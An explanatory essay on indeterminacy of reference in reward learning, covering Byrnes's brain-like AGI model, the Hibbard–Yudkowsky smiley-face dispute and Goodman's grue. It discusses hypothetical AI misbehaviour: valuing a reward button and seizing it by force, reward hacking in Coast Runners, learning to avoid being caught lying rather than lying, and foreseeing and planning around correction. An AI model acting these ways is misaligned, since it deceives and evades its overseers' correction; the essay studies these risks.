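# Can a History of Rewards Determine What an Agent Values? Indeterminacy of Reference in Reward Learning

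## How a reward attaches value to a concept

Indeterminacy of reference in reward learning is the problem of whether the rewards an agent has received can settle what in the world it has come to value. An agent is anything that perceives, acts and learns, whether an animal or a program. A reward is a signal of how well things are going for the agent at a given moment. More capable agents build a model of their surroundings and come to treat some of the things in it as worth pursuing, rather than just repeating the last successful movement. But any list of rewards is finite, and the agent will carry its pursuits into situations the list does not cover. Philosophers of language spent much of the twentieth century on a closely related problem, which is how a finite record of someone's use of a word could fix what the word means. AI safety researchers face the same difficulty when they ask what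 an artificial agent would want after training, and whether its designers wanted that too.

### Reward, value and world-model

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from rewards, separates reward from value. Reward arrives now: sugar touches the tongue, or the score in a game goes up. Value is a forecast. As Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, puts it, a value function gives each state of the world a number according to the future rewards the agent can expect from there, given how the agent tends to act. A restaurant doorway tastes of nothing, but a hungry person who can reliably get from the doorway to a dinner does well to rate it highly. The textbook formula is

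V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where s is the present state, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards from now onwards, E takes the average over what might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

Evolution or a programmer supplies the reward function, the rule that issues rewards. The agent has to learn the value function, as well as a world-model that it uses to predict and plan. The parts of the world-model are concepts, which are learned variables such as "cake", "smile" or "Ana". A concept in this sense is something inside the learner, and what it stands for outside the learner is a separate question.

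Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has previously received rewards, so that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. Sotala argues that such concepts make learning more efficient. If four different states all lead in one step to a rewarding fifth, an organism that groups the four under one concept can learn about all of them together. As support, Sotala cites an agent that the AI laboratory DeepMind trained on Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, the agent's internal representation placed screens with similar value close together even when they looked different, and placed similar-looking screens apart when their values differed. The system was small and the task narrow, but the result suggests that rewards can affect which concepts a learner forms as well as how much value those concepts carry.

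### Two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has developed a more detailed account in a series of essays on "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have the full range of human intellectual abilities and be built on the brain's principles of learning. Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026) divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its parameters start out random, so its early outputs are useless until experience gradually tunes them. The Steering Subsystem is essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem. It holds rules encoded in the genome, such as "when cold, get goosebumps" and "when undernourished, start rewarding the cortex for getting food". On this account, which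 Byrnes calls oversimplified, a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex run broadly similar learning algorithms, and they turn out so differently mainly because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while the person's rewards, say, high social status.

The Steering Subsystem has no access to learned concepts such as debt, popularity or soy sauce. Because the cortex learns from scratch, the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons, if any, will store a given pattern. Innate reactions therefore need their own sensory equipment. For example, mice run from an expanding dark blob overhead, which is often a bird. Byrnes argues that the blob detector has to sit outside the visual cortex, because a circuit fixed before birth could not be wired to the right cortical neurons. So one brain can contain both a crude innate detector for faces and a rich learned concept of a face, with no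 connection between them at birth.

The value function is part of the Learning Subsystem. It takes the agent's current thought, which can be anything the agent has in mind, including a plan, and produces a single number that estimates how good the thought is. The Steering Subsystem either keeps this estimate or overrides it based on its own information, such as a signal from the taste buds. The agent keeps thoughts that score high and starts to act on them, and it drops thoughts that score low. The value function learns from each override to make better estimates.

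In an artificial version, programmers would write the Steering Subsystem by hand. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes a slot in the source code where they could put any reward function they liked.

This account is a hypothesis about future systems that rests on a contested hypothesis about brains. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the brain model "far from validated in its details", but offers some support from a 2023 paper in *Nature*. The paper found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly where Byrnes's model would place specialized circuitry built by evolution, though this variety of cells could serve many purposes other than reward. Learning from scratch is the most disputed part of the model. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*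 (2026), Byrnes counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as an ally on the cortex, and most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, as opponents who believe in innate cognitive modules. If the opponents are right, some concepts may be innate, and innate rewards could perhaps connect to them directly.

Byrnes also expects that something brain-like, not large language models, will reach general intelligence. The Asterisk essay concedes that if language models are enough, his model has little relevance to AI safety. The problem of reference arises either way, because it applies to any learner that has its own concepts and receives a finite number of rewards.

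### One step of credit assignment

In Byrnes's worked example, he takes a bite of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. Circuits in his brainstem, which have no concept of cake, detect sugar and issue a reward. At that moment his world-model holds a thought like "myself eating prinsesstårta". Because he has never had the cake before, his value function had predicted little reward. The actual reward exceeds the prediction, and the resulting update raises the value attached to what he was thinking. Two years later, the idea of ordering a slice appeals to him before he tastes any sugar.

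That update is credit assignment. As a first approximation, Byrnes holds that whatever thought is active right now gets the credit. The rule falls out of the way such learning works. The value function takes the active concepts as its inputs, and correcting an error means adjusting the connections from inputs that were switched on. In the simplest arithmetic,

new value = old value + a × (reward − predicted value)

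for an active concept, where a is a learning rate, and no change at all for an inactive one. With a reward of 1, a learning rate of 0.5 and a prediction that starts at 0, the first bite takes the value of the cake concept to 0.5, the second to 0.75 and the third to 0.875. The corrections shrink as the forecast closes in on the reward. Byrnes's concept of tax law, which was idle throughout, stays where it was. (Real thoughts have several concepts active at once, which then have to share the credit.)

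A fuller version, temporal-difference learning, adds the value of the next state to the reward just received. Value then spreads backwards from the bite to whatever reliably leads to it. Sotala sees the same pattern in phobias, where a person who fears snakes turns down trips to the zoo, then grows anxious about situations in which someone might suggest one.

The active-thought rule attaches value to whatever thought is active, whether or not it caused the reward, so someone who wins a prize may credit hard work or lucky underwear. The timing of the update also matters. Byrnes imagines walking down the street thinking about last night's television show when a stranger punches him in the back. An instant update would leave him dreading the show. He thinks the brain mostly avoids this by switching attention to the blow before the update happens, though some stray association may get through.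 Food poisoning works differently, because nausea puts people off food they tasted a few hours earlier, when they are no longer thinking about it. On Byrnes's reading of the neuroscience, taste neurons stay flagged for several hours after firing, and the flagged neurons get the credit. The brain's wiring can also restrict which concepts a given signal can reach. "Active right now" is therefore a rough rule with known exceptions, but it is definite enough to reason with.

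In *social agency*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum disputes Byrnes's account of ordering the cake. Byrnes describes it as a plan that the brain works out with its world-model, while the critic suspects a socially learned association between hunger, or thoughts of food, and placing an order. If much of human behaviour is like that, rewards may build habits more than goals, and there will often be less to say about what an agent values than Byrnes's model implies. However, the objection mainly concerns how people use value once they have it, and an association also needs something inside the learner to attach to.

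Only what is already in the world-model can receive credit. People can like football because they have a concept of football. They might enjoy a pattern of sights and sounds they have no concept of if they came across it, but they cannot like it beforehand or plan to bring it about. Byrnes compares this to asking someone whether they already liked their boyfriend a year before learning that he existed. In *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes points out that an artificial agent's world-model contains no concepts early in training, and even later may contain none that matches what the reward code responds to. Rewards still arrive, and the credit goes to whatever the world-model does contain.

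### The smile example

Suppose designers want an agent that cares about people. They cannot code the rule "reward the agent when it cares about people", because the code has no access to the agent's concepts and the agent may not have the relevant ones yet. They can write a detector instead. A camera watches Ana, the agent's caregiver, and image software measures the shape of her mouth and eyes. Whenever the software detects a smile, the Steering Subsystem issues a reward of 1. Something like this is feasible. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes suggests that people have innate detectors for faces, gaits, speech sounds and soft touch, and that conventional machine learning could supply an AGI with equivalents.

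The agent brings Ana a cup of tea. She smiles, the detector fires, and the agent gets a reward while thinking something like "Ana is smiling at me". Here are four things it might come to value as a result.

| What the agent comes to value | What it would then try to bring about |
|---|---|
| The sensor | A positive reading from the detector, by whatever means |
| Smiles | Smiling faces, whoever they belong to |
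| Ana | Ana's wellbeing, including when she is out of sight |
| People | The wellbeing of people generally, strangers included |

The designers hope for the last row. Ana causes the smile, the smile causes the sensor reading, and the reading leads to the reward. The difference between Ana and people is one of scope, since the agent could care about Ana alone or about people in general. All four were present on the morning of the tea, when the detector went off because Ana, who is a person, smiled.

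### Which concept, and what it stands for

The sentence "The reward made the agent value Ana" conflates two links. The first is between the reward and a variable inside the learner, because the update raised that variable's value. The second is between that variable and Ana, a woman in the room.

A reward is linked to a variable by cause and effect. It changes certain parameters and not others, whether or not anybody can find out which, and an engineer could in principle log the changes. Byrnes is wary of the practicalities, since a brain-like AGI might have millions of unlabelled entries in its world-model and would keep changing them as it ran. But this is a practical difficulty, like tracing a fault through a very large machine.

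Suppose the log shows that the credit went to variable 4071, which switches on when Ana comes in but also switches on for a good photograph of her. If the variable stands for Ana, switching on for the photograph is an error, but if it stands for a certain look, the photograph is as good an instance as she is. The log of the update is consistent with both readings, because it records only that 4071 was on and that its value went up. Which reading is correct is a question of reference and extension. A concept's extension is everything it applies to, including cases the agent has never encountered.

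The two links are separate in an example that Byrnes uses for a different purpose. Tessa punches him in the stomach, but he mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, and afterwards he is skittish around Jessa. The blame went to the concept that was active at the time, which is still a concept of Jessa even though Tessa activated it. The punch cannot be what makes it a concept of Jessa, but earlier meetings with her might be.

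What a concept refers to can also become unclear while the agent still values it. Byrnes describes an AGI that values doing what its human wants and at first pictures the human as a single rational agent. Later it learns that the human has a brain made of neurons and contradictory wants that vary with context. The agent may value the same concept as before, but it is no longer clear what that concept refers to, and Byrnes does not think it obvious how this would resolve.

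The Asterisk essay uses Stevan Harnad's term from cognitive science, the "symbol grounding problem", for the question of how learned abstractions can trigger innate motivations. Harnad used it for the question of how the symbols in a thinking system connect to things in the world. Sharing the name can blur the distinction between the two questions. Byrnes's learned predictors, including the value function, are an answer to the essay's question because they explain how a hard-wired signal and a learned variable come to be connected, but they leave Harnad's question open.

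### Knowing what the designers meant

A capable agent could learn what the smile detector was for by reading the designers' notes. Byrnes agrees that it would understand their intention, but argues that understanding an intention is different from adopting it. He borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens land and announce that they created humanity but made a mistake: people were supposed to eat their children. The aliens ask everyone to line up for the missing gene. Even with proof that the story was true, people would understand the aliens' intention and still fight them.

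Byrnes's own case is milder. He has never taken cocaine. From his reading, he is confident that it would produce very intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him more or less neutral. Reading changed his world-model but barely changed his value function, which learns mostly from first-hand experience. Similarly, an agent's world-model can contain a perfectly accurate concept of "what the designers meant" that carries almost no value for the agent.

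Byrnes thinks an agent that wants to do what its designers mean is probably possible, but the designers would still have to produce that desire through literal code. Suppose they build a button that gives the agent a reward, and press it whenever the agent does as they intended. The rewards then coincide with the designers' intentions, with their approval and with presses of the button. An agent that came to value the presses might use force to obtain them.

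The button raises the same problem as the smile detector. In both cases the agent has a reward history, which is a finite record of the situations it met, what it was thinking in each and the rewards it received. Can that record ever determine that the agent values one particular thing, such as people, rather than Ana, smiles or the sensor?

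## Why many valued concepts fit the same reward history

Taken alone, it cannot. The argument for that answer has four premises:

1. A reward history covers a finite number of situations.
2. The agent's concepts also apply to situations outside the history, and the agent relies on them there when it judges plans.
3. For any finite history, some pair of concepts agree about every situation in it and disagree about a situation outside it.
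4. Rewards affect what the agent values only through the situations in which it receives them.

So the rewards are equally consistent with an agent that values one concept of the pair and an agent that values the other. If the agent values only one, something besides the rewards determined which.

Few people would dispute the first two premises. The fourth follows from Byrnes's account of credit assignment, since future situations don't affect the current update. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and a small counting example shows why it holds.

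### Counting the candidates

Four yes/no properties describe each situation in the smile example: whether the sensor fires, whether there is a smile, whether Ana is present and whether any human is present. Four of the 16 combinations are impossible because Ana is human and can't be present when no human is, which leaves 12. Here, a concept is any way of sorting those 12 into cases it covers and cases it does not. Each combination has two options, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 concepts.

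Suppose that Ana has smiled at the camera every morning for a year, and that the agent has spent the rest of its time in an empty room. In its history, the four properties were either all present, which brought a reward, or all absent, which did not. A concept fits this history if it covers the first combination and excludes the second. It may cover or exclude each of the other ten combinations, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 concepts fit. The four familiar candidates are among them, but they differ on some of the combinations the agent has not encountered.

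| Situation | Sensor | Smiles | Ana | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana smiles at the camera (met, rewarded) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Empty room (met, unrewarded) | no | no | no | no |
| A photograph sets off the detector in an empty room | yes | no | no | no |
| Ana smiles with her back to the camera | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A stranger smiles at the camera | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ana sits in view with a straight face | no | no | yes | yes |

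Another year of the same mornings would change nothing, because repeats leave the count where it was. A new combination halves it. If the photograph brings a reward, 512 concepts remain, and after all ten missing combinations only one does. (It would be the sensor, since the reward code pays out exactly when the detector fires.)

However, the list grows much faster than experience can shorten it. Adding one independent property, such as whether it is daytime, brings the total to 24 possible combinations and 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 concepts. If everything in the agent's history happened by day, 2²² = 4,194,304 of those concepts fit. Each new combination the agent observes halves the list, but adding the daytime property made it 4,096 times as long. LessWrong's *superexponential conceptspace* gives the general rule that n independent yes/no properties produce 2ⁿ possible descriptions and 2^(2ⁿ) concepts.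 The values of 40 such properties fit into five bytes of computer memory, but they produce over a trillion descriptions, and a learner open to every concept would have to see all of them to identify the right one.

Real learners need far less evidence because they never consider most of the possible concepts. The essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008) gives an example adapted from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*. A program has to learn which days are good for tennis from the sky, temperature, humidity and wind. There are 24 possible kinds of day, and so the same 16,777,216 concepts. But the program can only represent rules that, for each attribute, either require a particular value or allow any value, and there are just 109 of those. With a fifth attribute the number rises to 325, and about nine well-spread examples could narrow them to one. However, the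 program can never learn "play when it is sunny or warm", because its rules cannot express "or".

A restriction like that is an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. It can matter more than the data. If the agent in the smile example could only form concepts that require one or more of the four properties and ignore the rest, only 11 concepts would fit the year of mornings. A single rewarded photograph would then eliminate all of them except the sensor, whereas an unrestricted learner would still have 512 concepts left after the same photograph.

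The rewards leave open which of the 1,024 remaining concepts the agent will value, so the answer depends on how the learner itself is built. This does not mean the agent is likely to end up valuing something bizarre. Most of the 1,024 are arbitrary lists, such as "all four properties together, or else an unsmiling stranger whom the sensor mistakes for a smiling one". A bias toward simplicity would rule out nearly all of them, if the learner has such a bias and it is the right one. The agent's world-model also need not contain a variable for each concept, and credit can go only to variables it does contain.

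### The dispute over smiley faces

The smile example derives from a proposal by Bill Hibbard. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he argued that laws for robots, such as those in Isaac Asimov's fiction, would always be ambiguous, and that engineers should give intelligent machines emotions instead. They would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into a more capable machine as its source of reward. Hibbard also suggested rewards based on predictions of future happiness, health and wealth. He warned against reducing these to a single number such as average happiness, since a machine might then gain from the deaths of unhappy people.

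In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave this example of technical failure in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human. If so, a superintelligence rewarded by that network might cover the galaxy in molecular smiley faces.

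Hibbard replied on a mailing list on 5 June 2006 that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that the scenario contradicts itself because it supposes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

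Yudkowsky's message of 12 June granted that a superintelligence could tell them apart. But telling two images apart only requires comparing their pixels, whereas classifying them requires deciding which differences matter, and the pixels don't specify that. *Magical Categories* (2008) illustrates the point with a story that Yudkowsky says may not be true. Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorts another 100 photographs perfectly, but does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to detect the weather.

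The test on the second hundred photographs failed to expose the problem because, like the first hundred, they showed only cloudy tanks and sunny forests. Another year of Ana's mornings would fail for the same reason. Tank and weather allow four combinations, and a concept can include or exclude each one, so there are 16 possible concepts. Four of them fit both sets of photographs: tanks, clouds, both together, and either one. More photographs of the old kinds would not have ruled out any of these four, but a single labelled photograph of a tank in sunshine would have ruled out two.

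Yudkowsky also extends the count to images. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Suppose the training set has three smiles marked as positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked as negative. The machine is later shown a fourth smile, galaxies, nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. The training set fits both a rule that classifies the molecular smiley faces as smiles and a rule that doesn't. Which rule the machine follows depends on how it generalises, and more computing power would not change that.

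In a message of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky argues that the obstacle to correcting the machine is timing. While the machine is young, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody has occasion to mark one as wrong. By the time it can make them, the rewards from a vast number of smiley faces outweigh its programmers' frowns.

Hibbard gave his best answer in his message of 15 June. He argued that people broadly agree about how to classify things, and nobody thinks a tiny smiley face is a human being, so a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do. By then he had replaced the hard-wired recogniser with a 2004 design in which the machine keeps learning what human happiness is, guided by people's agreement. He accepted that some cases would be ambiguous, but thought the consensus was clear enough for people to understand one another and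 therefore clear enough for a machine.

A learner that can distinguish two things may still group them together, so Yudkowsky was right that the scenario contains no contradiction. But neither the image count nor the two rival rules show that a well-trained recogniser is even likely to count molecular smiley faces as smiles. His argument does support a weaker claim he made in 2011, which Loosemore (2014) quotes in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. Yudkowsky argues there that, even after a million training cases, nobody can take for granted that the simplest boundary around the positive ones would exclude every smiley face a machine could devise.

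Hibbard was right that his proposal involved much more than smiles, and that engineers could train a recogniser to reject tiny smiley faces. But this rules out only one known rival concept, and the problem is the rivals nobody has thought of. His appeal to consensus also has some force. People learn the concept "human" from a modest number of examples and mostly agree on the result, so at least one kind of learner has a suitable inductive bias. But Hibbard inferred that a superintelligence would classify within the human consensus because it and people both learn by reinforcement. This does not follow, since two learners can both learn from rewards and still generalise differently. Rewarding agreement with people adds examples only of cases they have already judged.

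Language models give his side of the argument some support that it did not have in 2006. In the 2026 revision of *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes accepts that they can arguably follow instructions in a common-sense way. He attributes this to imitation learning, which he thinks supplies most of their abilities. He does not expect a brain-like AGI that learns from rewards to have the same ability.

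Another argument in Yudkowsky's essay, which does not depend on strange images, is that people's judgements about a new case may rest on considerations that played no part in the old ones. He imagines showing a machine pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, and then asking whether it would be murder to turn off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage. No one in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations people weigh in her case did not affect how anyone labelled the pictures. Even a learner that shared every human bias about faces and bodies could not learn those considerations from the pictures.

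Even a perfect concept of a smile would not have been enough. A machine with that concept would seem to work well while it was weak, because it could only get smiles by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, Yudkowsky suggests, it would wire a face into a permanent smile and start making copies. The designers wanted happy people, and smiles were a good proxy only as long as nobody could produce them without happiness. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, later accepts that the machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy, and declares the smiley-face argument moot.

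Loosemore, who sides with Hibbard, proposes a safeguard in which code checks the machine's motivations against what its programmers said they intended. He argues that a machine that knew its reasoning was fallible would treat the programmers' protests as evidence of a mistake. But Byrnes distinguishes understanding an intention from adopting it, and a machine could do the first without the second.

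The whole dispute concerns a recogniser in the reward code, which in Byrnes's terms is part of the Steering Subsystem. For a brain-like agent, the problem comes up twice. Labelled faces have to fix what the recogniser responds to, and then the recogniser's rewards have to fix which of the agent's own concepts acquires value. A recogniser that classified every face in the universe as people do would solve only the first problem, because the agent's reward history might still fit smiles, Ana and people equally well.

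### Lying and getting caught

Byrnes gives an example that doesn't require superintelligence or molecular engineering. Suppose an agent receives a negative reward each time its supervisor catches it in a lie. It might come to dislike lying, or it might come to dislike getting caught. If the supervisor has caught every lie so far, both dislikes fit the reward history equally well, but only a dislike of lying would give the agent a reason to avoid a lie that nobody would discover.

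More training does not help here as it would with the tanks. Teaching the agent that undetected lies are also bad would require punishing one, which a supervisor cannot do without detecting it. If the agent tells a lie that goes unnoticed, it receives no punishment, which fits a dislike of getting caught better than a dislike of lying. So the evidence can separate the two concepts in principle, but with this kind of supervisor it can only count against the one the supervisor wants the agent to learn.

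The limitation comes from what Byrnes calls behaviorist rewards, which depend only on the agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. Reward code that could also inspect the agent's thoughts might respond to the intention to deceive, even if no one else found out. Byrnes sees such rewards as the only hope for a safe design, though he expects many plans based on them to fail.

The value function must also evaluate thoughts with no close precedent, such as a new invention or a plan to kill the agent's operator. According to Byrnes, it matches pieces of the new thought to old thoughts that led to rewards. A plan that involves an undetectable lie resembles past lies in one respect and past successes in another, and the reward history does not determine how much weight each resemblance should have. The concept of the reward signal is always among the candidates for what the agent values.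 Byrnes points out that new ideas are central to intelligence, so the agent will be most capable where past rewards give its value function the least guidance.

### Three grades of the problem

A reward history can fail to determine what an agent values in three ways, each more serious than the last, and they call for different responses.

**Separable rivals** are concepts that fit the history so far but give different answers about some situation the agent could meet. The table shows that sensor, smiles, Ana and people are separable from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Both combinations fit the total, but looking in the bag would show which one they bought.

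Any two candidates can be told apart, but the list may still never shrink to one. The encyclopedia compares the problem to drawing a curve through points on a graph. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. The count above ended only because it was limited to 12 combinations.

Engineers usually handle separable rivals by watching what an agent does and correcting it. Byrnes mentions an agent in the boat-racing game *Coast Runners* that collected points by going round in circles instead of finishing the course. The programmers could change the rewards and retrain it. He expects this to stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. A rival that further data could have exposed may then stay hidden until it is too late to correct the agent.

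**Inseparable rivals** are concepts that give the same answer in every situation the agent could ever meet, so no further reward could favour one over the other. The encyclopedia's example, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is that Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed in some direction, so nobody inside it could measure the difference. In the smile example, "Ana" and "the collection of all Ana's attached parts" are rivals of this kind because one is present whenever the other is. The count of 4,096 includes them as a single entry because it counts ways of sorting situations, and both concepts sort situations the same way.

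Philosophers disagree about how common and how worrying such rivals are. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin object that new instruments and background knowledge can distinguish theories that once seemed permanently indistinguishable, and that two theories with the same predictions may not be equally well supported. Many philosophers of science also want to see an actual rival before they lose confidence in a theory. For a reward learner, a tool that reads the agent's internal variables would be a new instrument in Laudan and Leplin's sense. Two concepts that no reward could separate might still correspond to different mechanisms inside the agent, so "inseparable" here means inseparable by rewards.

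**Indeterminacy** means that no fact of any kind makes one of the rivals the thing the agent values. This is more than a lack of evidence, since a question can have a right answer that no one can find. For example, someone could believe that Newton's universe has a definite speed that no one will ever know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes how the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine defended a version of this view about language, on which it is an illusion that each term refers to one determinate object.

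Quine distinguished a lack of evidence from a lack of fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he never held that an equally well-supported rival would cast doubt on the truth of a scientific theory. His claim about reference, by contrast, was that several translations of a language can be equally correct even though they assign different objects to its words.

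Nelson Goodman's riddle about the invented colour word "grue" concerns rivals that further evidence could separate. Quine's argument about reference starts from rivals that no possible evidence could separate, and concludes that reference is indeterminate. Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein begins by asking what could make it true that a person meant one rule and not another. Inseparable rivals lead to indeterminacy only if nothing beyond the possible evidence could make one answer correct. But besides its rewards, an artificial agent has wiring, learned parameters and a causal history that connects its variables to particular people and things. To show that there is no fact about whether the agent values Ana, someone would have to show that none of these picks her out.

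## Goodman's grue: which concepts carry over to new cases

Most of the 1,024 concepts that fit the year of mornings with Ana look contrived, and few people would expect an agent to acquire them. But it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with them. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty in 1946 and gave it its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

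### The new riddle of induction

David Hume's problem of induction is how to justify any inference from past cases to new ones. Goodman thought Hume had shown that no general justification exists, and asked instead what separates the inferences people accept from the ones they reject. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), a piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but a man in a room who is a third son does not support the claim that every man in the room is one. Both inferences go from "this F is G" to "every F is G", so their form cannot explain the difference. Goodman called a predicate, meaning a word or phrase that applies to things, projectible if past cases support extending it to new ones.

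He then invented a predicate that makes the problem acute:

*x is grue if someone examines x before time t and x is green, or if nobody examines x before t and x is blue.*

Let t lie in the future, and suppose that every emerald examined so far is green. Every one of those emeralds is also grue, so if the observations support "all emeralds are green", they seem to support "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree. But the two generalisations conflict about any emerald first examined after t, which would have to be green according to the first and blue according to the second. Neither generalisation implies that any emerald changes colour, and the emeralds already examined remain both green and grue.

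Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, defines grue slightly differently and sets the date at 1 January 2020. Emeralds have stayed green since then, which rules out this grue hypothesis but not those with later dates.

A version of the same problem arises in the smile example. Assume for simplicity that every face is either smiling or frowning. Call a face *smown* if it smiles before t or frowns after t. Every reward the agent received before t came while it was looking at a smiling face, and each of those faces was also smown. An agent that valued smown faces would bring Ana tea until t and then try to make her frown. Like "daytime" in the earlier count of concepts, "before t" is a property that stayed constant throughout the history.

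After t, the detector would still respond only to smiles, so later rewards would distinguish the two concepts. But the agent can get that evidence only once it has started upsetting her.

### Why the date does not disqualify grue

An obvious objection to grue is that its definition mentions a time. Rudolf Carnap similarly proposed in 1947 that predicates suitable for induction are purely qualitative, and that the others are "positional", meaning that their definitions refer to a particular time or place.

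Goodman answered with a companion term, *bleen*. Something is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would define "green" in terms of those words. For them, a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen, so their definition of "green" mentions a time. Each language defines the other's terms in the same way, so nobody can tell from the definitions which predicates are suspicious.

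The same swap works for faces. Let a face be *frile* if it frowns before t or smiles after t.

| Ana's face | Smiling | Smown | Frile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles before t | yes | yes | no |
| Frowns before t | no | no | yes |
| Smiles after t | yes | no | yes |
| Frowns after t | no | yes | no |

A learner whose basic variables were "smown" and "frile" would need to know the time to represent a smile, because a smile would be a face that is smown before t and frile afterwards.

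Several philosophers have tried to restore the asymmetry between green and grue. In 1960 Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein argued that a painter can represent green with one pigment but needs two for grue, one for each side of t. Goodman replied that a painter could just as well represent grue in a single picture with black and white cross-hatching. Dorst takes this reply to be the key to Goodman's position. Forbidding the cross-hatching means insisting on the customary way of representing things, and the asymmetry then rests on custom.

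Frank Jackson proposed a counterfactual test in 1975. If nobody had examined the emeralds in the drawer before t, they would still have been green but would not have been grue, so "green" passes and "grue" fails. The test makes sense to anyone who already knows that an emerald's colour does not depend on when people look at it. Someone who thought in terms of grue and bleen would say that an emerald's *grueness* does not depend on when people look, and would get the opposite result.

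Richard Swinburne's suggestion carries over better to machines. A person needs to know the date to tell whether a thing is grue, but not to tell whether it is green. Similarly, a circuit that detects smiles needs only a camera, while one that detects smown faces also needs a clock. Renaming the variables does not remove this difference. It would protect a simple learner that has no access to the time from learning the smown concept. However, a capable planner will have access to the date, and a rival concept could depend on something else, such as whether the agent is still in the laboratory.

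### Entrenchment

Goodman himself favored "green" because people have used it in a great many predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". He called this history of use *entrenchment*. On his definition, a hypothesis is projectible if some cases support it, none contradict it, some remain unexamined, and every conflicting hypothesis loses to one with better-entrenched predicates. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, so the greater entrenchment of "green" decides between them.

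Many philosophers find this unsatisfying because it describes what people do without explaining why they are right to do it. Goodman would have rejected the demand for any further justification. He held that, in both logic and induction, a rule of inference is justified by agreeing with the particular inferences people accept, and that people in turn give up inferences that break rules they are unwilling to change. John Rawls later named this mutual adjustment "reflective equilibrium".

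Even so, the record looks like an accident of language unless something explains it. One explanation is that people who relied on grue-like predicates with earlier dates would have been wrong every time a date passed. This is true, but it is another generalisation from past cases, and a sceptic could say that grue-like predicates fail before t and succeed after it.

Dorst instead objects that facts about entrenchment are no easier to establish than the facts about nature that Goodman hoped to avoid. Goodman held that the class of things a word picks out becomes entrenched, not the word itself. So to count past predictions about the class of green things, we have to know that people who said "green" were talking about that class and not the class of grue things. But everything they had called "green" before t belonged to both classes. Dorst concludes that Goodman's solution leads to Kripke's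 paradox about meaning.

An agent that learns from scratch poses a more practical difficulty, because it has made no predictions when training begins and so nothing is entrenched. The nearest counterpart to an entrenched predicate would be a variable that the world-model has already used successfully to predict other things. A "smile" variable might acquire such a record before the first reward, for example by helping the agent predict whether Ana is about to laugh. That would favour smiles over smown faces, but it would not decide between smiles and people, since variables for both could have excellent records. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence and neither has the better-entrenched predicates, Goodman counted both as nonprojectible.

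### Natural kinds

Quine tried to explain which concepts carry over to new cases by appealing to the learner's sense of similarity and how well it matches the world. *Natural kind* quotes his example of a learner rewarded for responding to a red circle. The learner will then respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle, because the ellipse is more like the circle. Quine argued that without some such "prior spacing of qualities", no one could acquire a habit, since all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different. If he is right, a learner cannot get all its standards of similarity from rewards, because it needs some before rewards can teach it anything.

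Quine thought natural selection explains why the human sense of similarity works as well as it does. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes how people come to group things differently as they grow up and how science eventually replaces the animal sense of similarity with theoretical standards.

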